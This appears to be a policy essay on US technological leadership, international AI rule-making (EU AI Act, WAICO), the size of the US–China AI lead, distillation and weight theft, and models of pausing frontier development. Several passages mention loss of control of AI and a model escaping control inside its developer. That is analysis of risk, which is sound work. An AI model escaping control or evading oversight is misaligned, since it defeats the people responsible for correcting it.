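A supplier can impose conditions only on its customers, but a country that sets a norm also influences people who buy nothing from it. American officials expect a lead in AI to bring this wider influence too. However, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, even though the United States proposed it while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The record is more mixed for genetic research, data protection and mobile networks, where some rules spread widely and others did not.

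### Leading and leadership

Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish leading (having the strongest technology) from leadership (setting rules that other countries accept). Usain Bolt was the world's fastest sprinter, they point out, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. They also distinguish following a country from buying or imitating its products. Toyota studied Ford's assembly lines to beat American carmakers, not to take direction from them.

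The distinction is useful, though Fang and Zhang, who work at universities in Beijing, do not always keep to it. They treat Serbia as a follower of China because it bought Chinese surveillance and smart-city systems, which by their own definition is only a purchase. A stricter test is whether a country has adopted a rule that it would not otherwise have had. That can happen when governments copy another country's practice, when companies must obey its law to sell there, or when a committee relies on its experts.

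### Asilomar and the copying of American rules

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. American researchers had developed it, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg had asked scientists worldwide to suspend the experiments the group found most worrying. The participants at Asilomar agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger.

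The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories built for dangerous germs. Only researchers with public funding had to comply.

Other countries soon adopted similar rules. West Germany's 1978 guidelines closely followed the American ones. Britain wrote its own, and a British working party had reported on the hazards weeks before Asilomar. Trade unionists and public representatives sat on the British committee that reviewed experiments. Several European governments borrowed from both the British and American models, so the United States was not the sole author of the rules even though it had the technique first.

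The rules spread easily, partly because foreign biologists had attended the meeting and went home to advise their governments. Those governments faced the same unknown danger, and adopting finished technical guidelines saved them a great deal of work. American scientists had also accepted the restrictions before asking anyone else to.

Other countries also followed the NIH when it began to relax its guidelines in 1979. By then researchers had found less danger than they had feared. In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright also blames competition, because scientists and companies in both Britain and the United States warned that strict rules would drive work abroad.

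The norm also failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most for security. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. Secret weapons laboratories did not aim to publish, so they lacked the good reasons that other researchers had to follow the guidelines.

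### Europe's market and the Brussels effect

American companies went on to lead the commercial use of genetic engineering, but the United States did not set the world's rules for genetically modified food. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in the late 1990s. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argues that market size determines who sets international regulations. A government with a large market can make access to it depend on following its rules, and its own companies lose less if other countries choose different rules. Most of the world goes along when the United States and Europe agree, but if they disagree, each promotes its own standard and recruits other countries to adopt it. In Drezner's account, technology matters mainly because it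 helps an economy grow.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's version of this power the Brussels effect. She argues that one jurisdiction can set rules for companies worldwide if five conditions hold:

1. Its market is too large for companies to give up.
2. Its officials have the skill and legal power to enforce the rules.
3. It chooses strict rules.
4. The rules protect something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
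5. Companies find one standard cheaper than several.

The last condition depends on a comparison of costs. Suppose meeting the European rule costs a company k, keeping a separate version for Europe costs d, and using the European version everywhere loses it w in business elsewhere. If it stays in Europe, the company applies the rule worldwide when w is less than d. It leaves if its profit in Europe is less than k plus the smaller of w and d. With k = 2, d = 3 and w = 1, it complies everywhere. If w rises to 5, it makes a separate European version, and if it also earns only 4 in Europe, it leaves.

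The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-known example. The EU had few large internet companies of its own, but it could fine foreign ones up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018, and Japan added protections for European data so that companies could transfer it freely. By early 2023 the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with data privacy laws, although some predated the GDPR.

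European law even affected American intelligence. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, because American agencies had too much freedom to search it. In October 2022 President Biden limited such surveillance by executive order and created a court to review complaints. The United States had the strongest internet companies and vast surveillance powers, but it rewrote its rules because those companies needed European data. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the agencies changed their conduct.

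Critics of the Brussels effect point out that companies can often divide their markets. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which put them outside the regulation. Governments can also copy the regulation's text without adopting its principle. China's 2021 privacy law shares many provisions with the GDPR but leaves state agencies with wide access to personal data.

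This kind of influence also has drawbacks at home. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit and halved the number of new ones. Many of the lost apps may have misused data, but a government that also wants to build national capacity in AI has to take the loss of new entrants into account.

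### Expert committees and 5G

Private committees of engineers, rather than parliaments, write many of the detailed rules for technology. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, so a committee's choice can become law in many countries.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of American and European companies to study who wins in these committees. They conclude that a company needs not only technical strength but also early notice of proposals and a national body that can present a single position on its behalf. European countries usually have one such body for product standards, whereas the United States has hundreds of competing organisations, so American companies often had less influence. In accounting, the United States had one strong standard-setter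 while Europe was divided, and American interests did better.

Huawei's lead in patents for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, does not prove that China now writes the standards, though many people cite it as proof. By one count in 2021, Huawei held about 15 per cent of the patents that companies had declared essential to 5G, more than any other company. But the standards bodies do not check these declarations. Holders also promise to license essential patents on fair terms, so they can collect royalties but have no veto over the standard. Huawei expected $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion from patent licensing over the three years to 2021, while the American chip designer Qualcomm earned over $6 billion from licensing in 2021 alone.

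Huawei changed the 5G standard in one well-documented case. In 2016 the industry group 3GPP had to choose how 5G networks would correct transmission errors. Huawei backed polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had invented, while Qualcomm favoured an older method called LDPC. After long arguments the members chose LDPC for the data that users send and receive, and polar codes for the much smaller control signals.

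Senior posts have given China less control than critics feared. A Chinese official headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, from 2015 to 2022, but the ITU did not approve New IP, Huawei's proposed redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Chinese companies did better on subjects that attracted less attention. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that they were shaping the ITU's facial recognition standards, which governments in Africa and elsewhere often adopt as policy.

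None of this protected Huawei's sales. Fang and Zhang ask why so many governments followed the United States in banning equipment that was both cheap and advanced. The United States had no large manufacturer of 5G radio equipment, so it seems to have led the bans without a technological lead in that equipment. American strength in chips helped, however. In January 2020 Britain decided to give Huawei a limited role, but it banned the company's 5G equipment that July, after Washington had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology and British security officials had lost confidence in the likely replacement chips.

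American pressure on Huawei also weakened American influence over standards for a time. After the Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist in May 2019, some American engineers stopped contributing to committees that included Huawei, because sharing technology there might break the law. The department changed the rule in June 2020 so they could take part again.

Counts of China's activity in AI standards also need to be read with caution. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, report that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with two international standards bodies in 2025, many of them about AI and the internet. They acknowledge a debate over whether such numbers reflect expertise or an effort to maximise volume. Committee posts can be just as hard to interpret. The first chairman of the main international committee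 on AI standards worked for Huawei, although an American organisation ran its secretariat.

### European rules for American models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, tests whether a large market still gives the EU the power to set rules when almost all the leading developers are foreign. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

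These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use them against American companies.

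The conditions for a Brussels effect hold better for some of these duties than for others. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so a European requirement to test it or secure it against theft protects users everywhere. But developers can choose release dates country by country. Knight (2025), in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, warned that Meta and Apple had already decided not to deploy their models in the EU. Both companies brought their main AI assistants to Europe that spring, so in those cases Europeans mostly faced a delay.

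A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Independent experts drafted the code with help from about a thousand participants. The safety chapter builds on risk policies that American developers had already written. The American lead therefore influenced the content of a European rule even though the US government did not write it.

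Fang and Zhang describe the EU as ahead in AI regulation but not a leader, because few other countries follow its model. This seems too harsh if one also counts how American companies behave. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also shares some features with the European one. But the EU has much less power over a Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model and earns nothing in Europe. No leading Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories.

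The Act also leaves out AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Regulators can use access to a market to control what companies sell there, but this gives them little influence over a hacking unit with its own model.

### American refusals and China's new organisation

The United States has had some success in proposing AI rules. It helped draft the OECD's 2019 principles, which call for transparency and accountability and have since been adopted by more than 50 countries. Singapore's AI framework also resembles the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but this does not show which country followed the other. Fang and Zhang count the framework as another sign of American leadership, although Singapore first published it three years before the Blueprint.

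More recently Washington has often declined to join international AI initiatives. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance promised American leadership, his delegation refused to sign the joint statement. Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, notes that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against a UN scientific panel on AI in February 2026. But the United States and China are both among the 91 countries and organisations that support the declaration of the 2026 New Delhi summit, according to 新浪网's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026).

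IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an American official, rejected a global framework for AI at a June 2026 meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. He instead unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which urges governments to focus on growth rather than restrictions. Putting growth first is also a norm, and American companies would like others to adopt it. But the declaration offers little help to a government that wants to know how to test a model or report an accident.

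The UN process continued without American enthusiasm. Representatives from 170 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Wide attendance does not make agreement easier. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and prefer many overlapping groups to one central authority. This arrangement suits a leading country that works with its allies, but it also lets a rival found its own group.

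On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). By 12 August it had 38 founding members. In November, China became the first country to ratify the treaty (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026), and Russia's government accepted it the same month (Вести.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

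According to the Russian policy analyst Сытник in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, each member of the organisation has one vote on its council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation covers only civilian AI. China hosts the headquarters, and the treaty doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor may provide. The treaty also creates no permanent independent body of scientific experts, although the organisation plans to help coordinate technical standards. A country with few experts of its own may therefore depend on China's experts, even though it has an equal vote.

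China also offers practical help, including 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. This may attract members better than a declaration of principles. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* describes a fear that rich countries will use safety rules as a pretext to deny technology to others, and cites the American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Export controls meant to protect the American lead thus gave China an argument for its own organisation.

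WAICO's membership shows the limits of China's appeal. No G7 or EU country is a founder, and India, which hosted its own AI summit and, like China, wants to speak for developing countries, has stayed out. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. If the United States acts on that warning, some governments will have to choose between the two groups, but others may avoid both.

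So far, no one has followed a rule written by WAICO. Wong and Fedasiuk think the greater danger is that Chinese rules will spread along with cheap Chinese infrastructure and models. One Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from any source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes politically unwelcome material. Meeting this requirement in a small foreign market would be expensive and embarrassing for an American company.

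Their warning is mostly a forecast, since they do not name a foreign government that has adopted this test. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, which would be better evidence of influence if either country enforced them. Chinese rules can also spread without any foreign government's agreement, when developers abroad build on Chinese models. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, and their political slant remains when people run them on their own computers and remove the basic filters.

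When the United States declines to propose rules, its lead in AI works mainly as a veto. Other governments cannot easily reach a meaningful agreement on frontier models without the country where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based. American companies also supply much of the knowledge behind rules written elsewhere, as they did for the European code. But the European Union decides which of their practices become compulsory in Europe, and China can offer developing countries a forum that the United States has not. The United States can use its veto to protect American companies from some unwelcome rules, but not to make foreign laboratories test their models or report accidents.

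## How long a lead lasts and whether it can be spent on safety

The United States may be unable to make foreign laboratories test their models, but American developers that are far enough ahead can take longer to test their own. This is the argument that ties national capacity most closely to AI safety. A developer with a year's lead can stop for six months to work on safeguards and still be ahead, whereas one that is level with its rival would fall behind.

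Amodei made this case in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Qian quotes Amodei's condition that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes".

### How far behind China is

Nearly all published estimates of a lead measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A government planning a pause needs the forward-looking figure, which is a forecast.

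The figures also measure different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines many tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight models with older closed ones, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla makes a similar comparison using the length of task a model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes work by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who compared scores on published test questions with scores on questions that testers keep secret. The most recent figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026.

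| Estimate | Period or date | Lag behind the American or closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, combined index | average since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| Tveit Ihle, published questions | before June 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, secret questions | before June 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, open-weight models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
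| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | up to 9 months |

Tests with secret questions are probably more reliable, because developers can train their models, even unintentionally, to do well on published questions. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, measured them running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the leader on a widely used index, a much larger gap than four months suggests. Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average for this reason.

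Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But a difference in test scores does not show how many months apart the models are, and the last few points can take a long time to gain. A similar comparison in November showed a larger gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although part of that difference came from tests that Artificial Analysis had just added.

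A fair estimate of the lead seems to be six to nine months, well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

The American lead in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put it at roughly ten to one, though its chart gives the United States 77 per cent of world capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about 6.5 to one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American companies also spend more. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

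RAND also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025. By Epoch's measure they did not, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Still, the large American advantage in compute has produced a surprisingly short lead of a few months.

### Where the lead leaks

IFP's explanation is that China learns from American work. IFP estimates from past growth in capabilities with compute that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens this by about six and a half months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites the analyst Saif Khan's similar judgement that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for IFP, so the two estimates may not be independent.

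Some of the leakage happens through ordinary science. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how know-how reaches laboratories with less compute through gossip, job changes and the reconstruction of published results. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Other developers released reasoning models soon after OpenAI's first. Knowing that something works saves followers from spending money on ideas that fail. They also pay less for specialised training data and practice environments, which get cheaper a few months after the leaders first buy them.

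The evidence for distillation is extensive, but most of it comes from the companies that complain about it. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had reported three Chinese firms for using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had reported five firms and more than 180 million messages in five months. Better detection may explain some of that increase.

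There is also experimental evidence that distillation works. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This result does not show how much Chinese companies have gained from distilling American models. A simple ban on distillation would be a mistake because, as CNAS (2026) points out, developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

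Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. It also expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning protects coding ability less well, because customers who pay for code must receive it. Coding is also one of the areas where Chinese laboratories seem to have copied most.

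Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, could remove a lead overnight. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Most of the evidence is about how vulnerable weights are to theft. RAND concluded in 2024 that frontier laboratories were not on course to protect their weights against a capable state. People with permission to use a model can also leak its weights. In 2023, someone put Meta's LLaMA weights online about a week after Meta had offered them to selected researchers.

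Staff also take knowledge to China, both legally and illegally. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. Several prominent researchers have returned to China openly, including Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist. But Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips, so the loss of knowledge through departing staff looks smaller than the attention to individual returnees suggests.

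Blocking one route to a substitute delays a rival only until another route succeeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each route its own monthly chance of success and adds the chances together. Suppose distillation would take a rival 12 months on average, while theft and independent research would take 24 months each. The combined rate is 1/12 + 1/24 + 1/24, or 1/6, so the rival waits six months on average. If the leader stops distillation completely, the average wait rises to 12 months, and any further effort to lengthen it has to go into security.

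Commey also points out that withholding a model can delay defenders more than the adversary it was meant to delay. A foreign intelligence service may find another route to the capability faster than a small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer can.

### Gan's catch-up equation

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden his AI laboratory to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around the same idea. The follower's progress has two parts, its own research and what it picks up from the leader:

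dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ(F − B)

- F and B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower. The scale runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research at the start.
- e^(γt) is the growth of its research capacity. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so capacity doubles every year.
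- φ(B)/φ(0) is the help that research gets from better models. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- δ(F − B) is diffusion, here meaning know-how that passes from the leader to the follower. The follower closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so this term shrinks as the gap does and disappears when the two are level.

The effect is easiest to see if the follower's own research speed stays constant. Call the initial gap G and let u = δG/a, which compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader halts. The follower then catches up in

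T = ln(1 + u)/δ

In this example, one unit is the progress that the follower's own research makes in a month. With a gap of G = 29.5 units and a diffusion rate of δ = 0.133, diffusion at first adds about 3.9 units a month, so the follower moves at 4.9. At that speed it would reach the leader's present position in six months, which is how people usually measure a lead. But once the leader stops, the follower slows as it catches up because it has less left to copy. After six months it has covered over two-thirds of the gap but is moving at less than half its original speed, and it needs 12 months in all to close it.

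Gan's full model also gives 12 months for a follower that is six months behind, but he chose its parameters to produce that result. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's calculation shows that for both to hold, the follower must get about 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, a share that nobody has measured.

If the follower relies more on its own research, the extra time disappears. A follower that keeps pace without any diffusion catches up in 6.0 months. One that has as much compute as the leader, also without diffusion, needs only 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had when doing the same work half a year earlier.

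The leader can also slow down without stopping. As long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it. In Gan's calibration, keeping that pace takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. This result seems far too favourable to the leader, and it depends on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. It also assumes smooth diffusion, but a thief who takes the weights closes the whole gap at once.

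### What a pause does to the danger

Time in hand improves safety only if the danger falls while the leader waits. Gan represents the danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe or loss of control if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having models of a given capability in use. k(F) · dF/dt is the danger of building stronger models whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and it disappears when development stops. Accumulated safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers. In Gan's example, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. He assumes that half of this learning needs no compute set aside for it, so a year in which companies serve customers but do no dedicated safety research would still cut the hazard to about 60%.

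Gan's model gives an 80 per cent probability of catastrophe if both countries race. If the leader halts for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the probability falls to 29 per cent. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The high starting risk is an input from the AI Futures Project, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on what happens after one country reaches the top of the scale. Gan's main version assumes that the first country to get there can end the danger from both programmes. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries gives a 7 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the other country carries on to the top as well, the same pause gives 79 per cent.

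How a leader slows down also matters. In the model, a rule that caps monthly risk at home raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up.

### Why an agreed pause gets harder to police

Both countries could avoid being overtaken by pausing together, but each would need to know that it could respond in time if the other secretly resumed. Gan shows that responding in time gets harder as the pause goes on, even if both sides comply and the visible gap never changes, because both keep installing chips. A government that cheats two years into the pause has far more compute for its secret programme than one that cheats on the first day.

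To work out how much monitoring would deter cheating, he gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 in an open race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. With less time, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance, and in the example neither country will pay for a detection rate above 0.056 a month.

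| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | no |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8; if monitoring costs twice as much, it never starts. If both sides commit to doing the same safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because keeping it becomes more valuable.

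Gan's mechanism is more convincing than his dates, which depend on payoffs he chose for illustration and shift a great deal when he changes those payoffs. If he uses the risks from his own simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, an open race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart, and the cheat knows it.

Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues, as Anthropic does, that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Gan's model gives this some support, since a follower with equal compute would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the follower in his model also becomes harder to satisfy if it expects to lose an open race. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control at stake instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.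 The follower's position then resembles Stalin's in 1946, when he had little to gain from freezing an American advantage.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a pause would become harder to police over time. Governments would probably forbid training runs above a certain size, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers' estimates of that reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. After two years, a dangerous run might need anywhere from a ninth to less than a three-thousandth of the original compute, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Inspectors also cannot confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore wants controls in place before anyone trains the most dangerous systems, while a few factories still make nearly all the advanced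 chips.

### Forethought's case for relying on compute

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead. In Parrack's view, the country's main advantage is that it has about nine times China's compute, and its models' lead of a few months matters much less.

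The argument starts with a leading American laboratory that has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because experiments depend on earlier results and researchers get in one another's way. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast. A square-root rule like Gan's gives nearly the same figure (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). The American laboratory would need only about 29 per cent of its compute (1/3.5) to match the Chinese laboratory's speed, and could put the rest into safety, security and serving customers.

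The same reasoning applies to using AI. If China puts half of its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, the United States has 17 times as much compute left for using AI (8.5 units to China's 0.5). If three American companies each matched China's research compute separately, the United States would still have 15 times as much left. Parrack compares this to having many more AI workers, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker.

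The 29 per cent figure does not depend on the square-root rule, because two equally efficient laboratories with equal compute should work at the same speed under any rule. But it does not account for diffusion. Parrack suggests that the United States could extend its lead by using twice as much compute for research as China. Under the square-root rule, it would then move at 1.4 times the speed China could reach without copying. In the simple version of Gan's equation above, with copying unchecked, a six-month American lead would still shrink to about two months. Parrack does want American laboratories to use the time to improve their security, and the plan works only if they succeed.

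Parrack's ratio of 1.9 also makes Gan's 12 months look optimistic, because it implies that China's own research runs at about 53 per cent of the American pace, four times what Gan assumes. In Gan's results for followers six months behind, catching up takes 7.6 months at a relative pace of 42 per cent and 6.0 months at 71 per cent, so at 53 per cent it would take about seven. Applying the same square root to IFP's 16-fold compute advantage would give about nine months. A halted American leader might therefore have seven to nine months before China caught up, if the lead is really six months and nobody steals the weights.

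The advantage in compute does not automatically protect the country either. Much of the compute belongs to companies that sell their services worldwide and would have to agree to use it for defence. Extra AI workers help a bank only if it lets them repair its systems, and an attacker may need just one neglected machine. The models already in use also carry some risk, the h(F) term in Gan's equation, which remains even if research stops.

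The ratio could change. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, will still be behind in 2027 and 2028. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had allegedly delayed releases after losing access to rented chips. But the US advantage in chips depends partly on export controls, which Washington has repeatedly relaxed and tightened.

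### The dispute over pacing

Support for pacing AI research grew quickly in 2026. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea in September, after Amodei's essay.

Supporters mean different things by spending a lead on safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly.

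President Trump rejected the idea, vowing in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. In June he had told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "we're beating China by a lot". If so, the country has time for safety work. But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Sacks's argument is at least consistent, but it treats all lost time as equal, when a month spent securing the weights against theft may protect more of the lead than it uses up.

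Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough. In Washington, she met people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Many also pointed to China's electricity, data or popular open models, which do not directly measure who has the best AI. If policymakers keep finding new reasons to feel behind, a bigger lead will not make them more willing to slow down. Amodei's case would be more persuasive if it included a number, such as three months of extra testing whenever the measured lead exceeds nine months.

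Anthropic's own policy shows how hard the condition is to meet. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with Amodei's argument, but the policy depends on Anthropic's own lead, and its closest competitors are OpenAI and Google. Anthropic could be only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor even if the United States were nine months ahead of China.

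### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

Companies have used a lead for safety work a few times. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between that model and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after months of safety testing. The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave software makers time to fix flaws.

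In each of these cases a company used time for safety by delaying a release, but none of the cases shows that the company also slowed its research. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 did interrupt development, but they followed dangerous incidents and were not a planned use of a lead. There is no clear case of a government slowing its country's frontier AI development because it had months to spare.

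Delaying releases may nevertheless be the easiest way to start using a lead for safety. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would also wait six months longer for something new to copy, so the real gap might hardly change. The delay would hurt customers and defenders who need the better model, and it would not remove the danger of a model escaping control inside the company that built it. The voluntary early access for officials under Executive Order 14409 is a much shorter delay, at most 30 days.

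## How pursuing a lead changes what rivals and firms do

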